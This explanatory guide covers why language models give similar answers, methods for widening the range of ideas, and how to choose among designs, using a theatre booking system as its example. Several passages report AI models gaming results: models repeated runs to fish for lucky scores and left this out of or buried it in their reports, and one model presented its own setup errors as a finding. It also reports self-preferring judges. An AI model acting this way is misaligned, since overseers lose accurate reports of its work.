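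Deng and colleagues compared starting points using only the first fitness product that each person or model session proposed. Ten identical ideas would cover 3 of the 28 categories in their coding scheme. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's first ideas vary less than engineers' do because post-training makes common answers more common than they were in the pool. Pooling alone would not have this effect. If 60% of engineers would propose a hold, a model that matched the pool would propose one in 60% of its sessions, and ten sessions would vary about as much as ten engineers chosen at random.

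### What post-training removes

In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed that the people who rate answers are partly responsible. Raters tend to prefer the more typical of two answers, even when both are equally correct. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, describe this finding and give the standard formula for the ideal result of preference training:

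trained(*y*) ∝ original(*y*) × exp(reward(*y*) / β)

Here original(*y*) and trained(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose that all booking designs are equally good, but raters add a bonus of α ln original(*y*) for being typical. The exponential then becomes original(*y*) raised to the power α/β, so:

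trained(*y*) ∝ original(*y*)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Probabilities of 60% for a hold, 30% for a queue and 10% for later assignment then become about 78%, 20% and 2%, just as they would if the temperature were lowered to 0.5.

The formula can narrow the answers even if raters have no such bias, because the exponential magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose two designs start out equally likely, one earns a reward 0.1 higher, and β is 0.05. The higher-reward design becomes *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, and the model proposes it 88% of the time.

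Preference training is only one stage of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the loss of diversity at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. It compared the embeddings of 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks. The table gives each change as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

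| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before any preference training. Its example answers came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's training started from the Think version after it had lost 62% of its diversity, so the broader examples seem to have restored some of it.

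The Think version's stories became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories were equivalent to about 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9. A judging model still preferred the trained versions' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons.

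Part of the lost diversity came from wrong answers disappearing. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers with each other, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on tasks with strict formatting instructions.

Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which restored almost no diversity. They conclude that changing how a trained model is used cannot fix the problem by itself. But this was the only such change they tested. They did not try prompts that ask for different kinds of answer, and several of these work well. A prompt can lead a model to answers it rarely gives, even though it can't restore the original probabilities.

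Not every model varies less than people do. Skobelev and colleagues compared how often two answers to the same survey question matched. For three of the four small models they tested, answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those of real respondents. On programming problems, some models gave more varied answers than human programmers before further training. Training on human answers brought all four models close to the human level of variety on both tasks. This training needs a large collection of human answers to similar requests, and the theatre has no such collection of booking systems.

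### Lists that repeat, and models that agree

Early ideas in a session influence later ones, an effect psychologists call fixation in people. If a model's first fitness product is a smart device that tracks progress, the next few may also have sensors and charts. Deng and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o sessions added new categories at the same rate, about 1.02 per idea out of a possible 3. The influence of early ideas can therefore narrow a list of ten from one session, but it doesn't explain why lists from ten separate sessions resemble each other.

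Switching to another company's model may not help much. According to Dhingra's summary of work by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, repeated answers from one model converge on the same ideas, and independently trained models from different developers also resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues named this problem the "Artificial Hivemind" in 2025.

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found the same with five models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. They asked the models for solutions to 81 design problems, from irrigation systems to promoting diversity at a university, and every model's most frequent keywords tended to be about digital technology.

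Each user may still be better off. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Deng and colleagues cite a later analysis of 41 million research papers, which found that scientists who used AI tools were more productive but science as a whole covered fewer topics. A theatre loses little by choosing the same design as its neighbours, unless they all rely on one payment company and an outage there stops sales at all of them.

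### Asking for an unusual answer

The easiest remedy is to add one sentence to the prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12 creative tasks: eight-sentence stories, unusual uses for everyday objects, and advertising slogans. They generated 150 answers for each combination of model, task and method.

The baseline prompt already called for a novel response. The new sentence called for an answer that would "stand out from other responses that might be generated" for the task. This wording gives the model something to avoid, whereas "novel" could refer to almost anything. The mean pairwise distance between answers rose by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model. Software-scored quality rose by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, and token use increased by about 10%.

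Telling a model to avoid the obvious answer doesn't specify an alternative, so many sessions may all choose the second most common answer. If the theatre's team tells ten sessions to avoid the usual design, it may get ten designs that all use a queue.

### Planning the directions first

Ibrahim and colleagues' stronger method divides up the possibilities before the model generates any answers:

1. One request asks the model for five broad directions. They must differ in content, not just in tone or format, and each must leave room for many answers.
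2. A program assigns an equal share of the answers to each direction, here 30 out of 150.
3. Each answer comes from a separate request that includes one direction and the sentence about standing out.

No session receives another session's answers, so they can all run at the same time. The researchers also tried letting the model answer normally, then showing it that answer and two others and requiring it to write something different. The table compares the methods with the baseline prompt. The diversity and cost figures are for GPT-5.4, and the last column gives the average across all three models.

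| Method | Increase in mean pairwise distance | Tokens, relative to baseline | Answers needed to match the spread of 150 baseline answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an answer that stands out | 0.04 | 1.1 | 18 |
| Plan five directions and ask for answers that stand out | 0.17 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Show the model three earlier answers and ask for a different one | 0.17 | 3.7 | 7 |

About seven answers from the five planned directions were spread as evenly across clusters of similar meaning as all 150 answers from the baseline prompt. The gain in pairwise distance was 0.25 with Claude and 0.13 with Gemini.

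Showing the model earlier answers required more generation because every final answer needed a first attempt. It was better at preventing near-duplicates, so it suits a team that already has a list and wants to extend it. The choice of examples matters. When every session included the same three representative answers, it took about 24 answers to match the baseline's spread, more than with the added sentence alone.

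Software judged both quality and diversity in these experiments, and the tasks were much shorter than an engineering design. The researchers also tried only five directions, so the best number for another task is unknown.

### Ordinary people and short titles

Deng and colleagues addressed the narrow starting points and the fixation separately. They gave each session a persona, a short description of someone whose point of view the model should take. They drew 99 personas at random from a public collection, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and a hospice nurse supervisor. For comparison, they also used personas of 99 well-known people in the fitness business, such as the co-founders of Peloton and Fitbit.

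To reduce fixation, they had the model write short titles before any full descriptions:

1. The model lists ten ideas, with only a short title for each.
2. It reviews the titles and changes them to make the ideas bolder and more different.
3. It expands each title into a one-sentence description.

A title contains fewer details than a full description, so less text steers the model's next idea in the same direction. The table shows how many distinct category combinations appeared among roughly 990 ideas in each condition. The 99 people in the study covered 208 combinations.

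| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Short titles, then revision | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Well-known entrepreneurs | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas with short titles | 264 | 263 | 274 |

Personas and short titles work better together because they address different causes of resemblance. With GPT-4o, ordinary personas raised the number of categories covered by ten first ideas from 8.7 to 14.1, about the same as for people. But each session then stayed close to its persona, and the number of new categories per idea fell from 1.02 to 0.88. Adding short titles raised that number to 1.07.

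The same procedure did not help people. Deng and colleagues had 83 people write ten short titles and then revise them to be more different. They covered 184 combinations, while the same number of people who only listed ideas covered 196. The model with personas and short titles covered 240.

The timing of the revision seems to matter. In a separate test, GPT-4o first wrote ten full ideas one at a time, then revised them to differ more from each other. This raised the number of combinations from 85 to 103 without personas, and from 190 to 203 with them. Some of the benefit in the main experiment may therefore have come from requesting all ten ideas at once. Either way, the team should ask for differences while the designs are still titles.

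The experiment measured how varied the products were, not whether anyone would want them. Personas may also help less with a booking system, because a hospice nurse and a library campaigner have different exercise needs but could use the same booking mechanism. Personas are probably most useful when the team wants to serve different customers, such as people who book for a group or people who can't use the website.

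### Asking for probabilities

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". A program then draws one joke at random according to those probabilities. Asking for a range of jokes makes the model include some besides the most probable one, which it usually gives when asked for a single joke.

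Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares plain requests for a list with requests that also ask for probabilities, using simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 92.8% of the possible answers, and adding probabilities reduced this to 87.2%. For Llama 8B, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. The original version of verbalized sampling covered less than the plain request, at 77.6% with GPT-4o and 89.3% with Llama.

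These models are old, but the theatre's team has little reason to request probabilities anyway, since it wants to read the whole list and doesn't need a program to draw one design from it. The percentages are also just text that the model generates, and a design labelled "5%" may turn up in half of the sessions.

### Keeping the best design of each kind

Evolutionary search keeps modifying the designs it has, whereas the methods so far stop after generating them. One version works much like the grid of attacks used in red-teaming. For the theatre, the grid could have four mechanisms along one side and three sets of components along the other. The model would adapt a saved design to fit a cell that is empty or holds a weak design, such as "queue, rented service". The team's simulation, in place of the judge used in red-teaming, would then test the result for double-booking and missing refunds.

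The main advantage of the grid is that a design competes only with others of its kind. In a single ranking, the price-band design that sold more tickets than there were seats would lose to any hold design that worked. In the grid, it stays until the model produces a better price-band design, so there is time to repair it.

The amount of work depends on the number of cells. At the red-teaming search's rate of 20 rounds per cell, the theatre's 12 cells would take 240 rounds, each with a new design and a test. That is reasonable if a simulation can do the testing, but far too much if a person has to read every design. The team also can't use the grid to find a mechanism it left off, so the planning step should come first.

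### What helps less than expected

Raising the temperature added little variety when Deng and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o, even though the typicality formula has the same effect as lowering it. The number of combinations rose only from 89 at a temperature of 1 to 97 at 1.5, and at 2 the text was often too garbled to categorise. Adding random text to the prompt isn't reliable either. In the test with shades of blue, a method that uses random strings to vary the answers produced 16 shades, two fewer than the plain request.

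Asking for creativity in general terms also does little to widen the set. Ibrahim and colleagues and Carichon and colleagues both used baseline prompts that asked for "novel" or "creative" answers, and the answers still clustered. Carichon and colleagues compared 25 prompts, several based on established multi-step creativity methods. Short prompts that asked for "wild" ideas, or for ideas outside the categories the model had already used, produced some of the most novel results.

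Ideas can be novel and still resemble each other. When the researchers added surprising adjectives to the problems, the ideas moved further from the model's usual answers but closer to each other. The five models' ideas also stayed similar, even with the best prompts.

Famous inventors are a weaker choice of persona than ordinary people, though better than none. Well-known founders may appear together so often in the training text that they lead the model to similar ideas. The difference is smaller with newer models. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the first ideas from the two kinds of persona were about equally varied. An ordinary persona is still a sensible default, mainly because it is free and needs no selection.

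Having a group of models discuss the problem is the most expensive of the methods that widen the set less than expected. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents, mostly copies of DeepSeek-V3, write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. When a group grew from three agents to seven, the effective number of proposals per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the group's total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

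The way the agents worked together mattered more than their number. Groups of junior researchers with no leader reached an effective number of 8.1, compared with 4.7 for groups of experts from different fields. A judging model rated the experts' proposals higher, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9. When all members of a group had equal standing, senior agents produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so seniority alone does not explain the loss of variety. Chen and colleagues attribute it to expertise combined with hierarchy.

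Psychologists have seen similar effects in human brainstorming, where people produce fewer ideas together than the same number of people do alone. One remedy, the nominal group technique, has everyone write down ideas before any discussion. The agents' proposals were also most varied at the start, when they had written separately. Splitting the agents into subgroups kept them disagreeing for longer. The theatre's team can get most of this benefit by generating designs in separate sessions and leaving any discussion until it has the full list.

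### Five directions for the booking system

The team can choose a remedy by running ten fresh sessions and comparing the designs. If every session begins with a hold, the starting points are too similar, and planned directions or personas should help. If the first designs differ but each session's list repeats itself, short titles are the better remedy.

The theatre's sessions mostly began with holds, so the team starts with a planning request:

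> We sell theatre seats online. No seat may have two owners, and everyone who pays must get a ticket or a refund. Do not write a design yet. Name five ways to stop two customers from getting the same seat. Each way must rely on a different mechanism and allow several designs. A change of database or wording does not count as a different mechanism.

It then sends the following request in five fresh sessions, one for each direction:

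> Use only this approach: [one direction]. List ten designs, each with a title of at most eight words. If two would work the same way, replace one. Include some that most engineers would not think of. Then describe the two that differ most from each other, in about 100 words each.

Fifty titles of eight words come to 400 words, and the ten descriptions add about 1,000, so the team can read everything in a few minutes. The directions might look like this:

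| Direction | One resulting design | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the seat | The hold lasts while the payment page is open, up to a fixed limit | Slow customers keep seats from others |
| Handle requests in order | One process takes all requests for a performance from a queue | Sales stop if the process crashes |
| Assign seats later | Customers buy a price band, and the server assigns seats after sales close | Customers can't choose their seats |
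| Separate the customers | Each customer sees a different set of free seats for five minutes | The best seats may go to people who don't want them |
| Charge only one customer | Several customers can authorise a payment for a seat, but the server charges only the first | The others have to start again |

Directions that sound different can still overlap. Showing each customer a separate set of seats for five minutes amounts to a hold on several seats at once, and a late payment could cause the same trouble as before. If both designs from that direction are holds, the ten designs fall into groups of 4, 2, 2 and 2, which is equivalent to about 3.8 alternatives, compared with 2.5 for the original ten sessions.

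Charging only one customer is a new mechanism for the team. Two people can want seat F12 at the same moment without either losing money, as long as a single operation decides who gets it. The design works only if the payment company can authorise a payment without taking it, which the team can check in the manual.

The planning request can also miss a mechanism, because the model that names the directions has the same tendencies as the model that develops them. In a final session, the team can therefore list the mechanisms found so far and ask for a design that uses none of them. Staff can also suggest designs, especially anyone who has sold tickets by hand. They should write down their ideas before they see the model's list, so that its designs don't narrow their thinking too.

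No published experiment has tested this combination of planned directions and short titles on engineering designs. The team can run a small test by labelling the mechanisms in ten designs from the old prompt and ten from the new one, then comparing how many different mechanisms each set contains.

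## Choosing among the alternatives

The theatre's team has ten designs from five directions and can build only one. A program can settle some questions about a design, such as whether it ever issues two tickets for the same seat. The team can answer the others only by judgment, which may include a model's.

### When a program can score the designs

An oracle's result does not depend on how well the design's description reads. The team can sort its questions by how it would answer them:

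| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a seat get two tickets? | Run the simulation and count |
| How many customers lose their seat while paying? | Simulate a busy sale |
| What does the system cost to run? | Add up the suppliers' prices |
| Can box-office staff explain it to a customer? | Ask the staff |

The second answer is reliable only to the extent that the simulated customers behave like real ones. If they all pay within a minute, short holds will look better than they are.

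When scoring is quick and reliable, generating many designs can work even if most of them are bad. Suppose only 2% meet every requirement. Among 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one good design is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and running the simulation will identify it. A search improves on this by having the model revise the best designs, scoring the results and repeating.

Anthropic described such a search in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce failures such as deception in small open models. An agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for 30 minutes and used the benchmark scores to decide what to try next. The main score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance a method closed, so going from 60% to 90% would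 count as 75%. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in Petri's simulated conversations, so it did more than raise one benchmark score.

If the score is badly chosen, a search can also produce a design that scores well but fails at its purpose. A booking system that refuses every sale never sells a seat twice, so the theatre's score has to count completed sales as well as duplicate tickets.

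A less obvious problem is that a design can score well by luck. Suppose a design loses 100 customers per simulated evening on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten runs of that same design will lose only about 92 on average, which looks like an improvement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. The theatre's team should therefore score the winning design again with new simulated customers, and use that result instead of the original score.

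### How well models choose without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

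The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

These labels are opinions too, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. The 77% comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for a clear difference. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. More effort seems to help Fable 5, since it scored 48% at the lowest effort setting.

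A judge with 60% accuracy is little help to a team choosing among many designs. Suppose eight designs enter a knockout contest, and the best one has the same chance of winning in every round. It has to win three rounds, so a judge that guesses will choose it 12.5% of the time (0.5³). A judge that is right 60% of the time will choose it 22% of the time, and one that is right 77% of the time will choose it 46% of the time. The team's designs may also be closer in quality than the pairs in the test, which would probably make them harder to judge.

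Two of the models' weaknesses suggest changes to the request. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions said not to. This reduced accuracy most when both proposals answered the same question, as the theatre's do. Removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three more correct choices.

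A second model may not give an independent opinion. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' choices of what to study next with those of papers' authors. Where models consistently disagreed with the authors, they partly agreed with each other. So if three models all recommend a queue, their agreement may only reflect a shared preference for queues.

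Models have similar trouble when choosing is part of a longer job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

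A poor judgement can spoil a sound plan, as happened in an earlier round of these tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that runs the theatre's simulation could likewise blame a design for a mistake in the simulation, so someone should check how each rejected design failed.

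### Separating self-preference from quality

Suppose a model compares 20 pairs of booking designs, each pairing one of the model's own designs with one from another model, and picks its own 14 times. Its designs may be better, or it may favour its own work. Self-preference bias is the part of the choice that quality does not explain.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to isolate it by comparing answers of equal quality:

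1. Twenty models answer the same 100 questions, and two other models score every answer from 0 to 10.
2. The researchers keep pairs of answers whose scores differ by at most 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommend cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.
3. Each of the 20 models judges pairs that include its own answer, once in each order. A choice counts only if the model picks its own answer both times.
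4. The model also judges equal pairs written by others. The researchers name one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the model picks it both times.
5. The bias is the share from step 3 minus the share from step 4.

Step 4 is necessary because judges are inconsistent. An unbiased judge that picks the same answer in both orders for 80% of pairs will pick its own answer both times in 40% of pairs, not 50%.

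| Judge | Picks its own answer both times | Picks the target both times | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | About 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear bias. More capable models were not reliably fairer. A score near zero can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer after the two answers swapped places, so it was choosing by position rather than content.

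The subtraction probably does not remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues also intend it to do this. Either answer in an outside pair can be the target, so a taste for length raises the count for some targets and lowers it for others. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The theatre's team gets the same result whether the judge recognises its own work or just likes that style, but removing the authors' names will not correct a preference for a style.

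A judge's limited ability can also look like self-preference. If a model cannot solve a problem, it may approve its own wrong answer because it does not see the error, and it might approve the same answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using models of similar ability for comparison. On mathematics problems, this correction lowered measured self-preference from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 30.6% to slightly below zero for Llama 3.2 3B. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

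The bias can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that judges of images and text built on Qwen models preferred the other model's work in 9 of 12 combinations. This is another reason to choose a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the designs.

Having judges compare answers on separate criteria reduces their bias somewhat. When Yang and colleagues had biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority choice, the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

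### Good on paper

Even experienced people can misjudge an idea that nobody has tried. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas or review them blind. The reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

A follow-up from 2025, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether that advantage remained after the ideas were carried out. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a person or a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's lead disappeared,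 and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

The models that wrote those ideas are old, but *IdeaTaste* (November 2026) found a similar weakness in six current models. The models wrote research proposals based on papers published up to 2025, and experts compared some of the proposals with papers from 2026, without knowing which were which. The models' proposals were closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. The comparison may favour people, because published papers describe ideas that have already been tried and worked well enough to publish. Still, a well-written description is poor evidence that a design will work, and a design nobody else has thought of is more likely to be weak than to be an overlooked opportunity.

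A hasty trial can also be misleading. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents whose proposed directions impressed expert reviewers. The agents quickly dropped those directions because of results from poor or artificial data, and the reviewers rejected both finished papers.

### A selection procedure

No published experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step deals with one of the problems above.

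The team should fix its criteria before generating anything, because otherwise it may choose criteria that suit a design it already likes. The theatre's essential requirements are the two in its critique request. It would also prefer that customers can choose their seats, staff can explain the system, and Priya can repair it quickly. The list should stay short because each extra requirement could rule out a sound design.

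Running the oracle first leaves fewer designs to compare. Suppose a team starts with ten designs, and four remain after it drops those in which the simulation finds faults and merges those that use the same mechanism. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 90 requests for ten designs but 12 for four.

The team should hide who wrote each design from the judge. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), telling a judge that work is its own or someone else's can bias it in either direction. The team should also rewrite every design in the same short format, with numbered steps and no sales language, so that differences in style are less visible. Someone then has to check that the rewriting didn't remove any important steps.

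**Compare in both orders, one criterion at a time.** The judge should be a model from another family, in a fresh session for each request:

> Here are two booking designs, A and B. For each criterion below, name the better design and quote the step that decides it. If the steps do not show which is better, write "cannot tell". Do not name an overall winner.

The request leaves out the prompt that produced the designs. It also leaves the weighting of the criteria to the team. The replies for the queue and the design that charges only one customer might look like this:

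| Criterion | Queue shown first | Queue shown second | What the team records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can choose their seats | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No difference |
| Staff can explain it | Queue | Charge one | No verdict |
| Priya can repair it quickly | Queue | Queue | Queue |

On the second criterion, the judge picked whichever design came first, so its preference is worthless. The team can ask the box-office staff instead.

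The team should build quick prototypes of two dissimilar designs, each testing whatever is most likely to make that design fail. For the queue, the team could crash the process during a simulated Christmas sale and time the restart. For the other design, it could use the payment company's test service to try authorising several cards and charging only one. The team should decide beforehand what counts as failure, such as a restart that takes more than two minutes, and check that a bad result is not caused by a fault in the prototype.

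The candidates should differ in mechanism because similar designs tend to fail together. If each of two designs has a 60% chance of working and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance may be little higher than 60%.

**The team should keep one option that the model ranked low.** The judge might put the price-band design last because customers can't choose their seats, but it is the only one of the original ten designs that keeps working during a payment outage. The team can save the description without building the design, and record the fault that the simulation found and what would justify another look, such as a second long outage at the payment company. One such option is probably enough, since most designs that look weak to every judge are weak.
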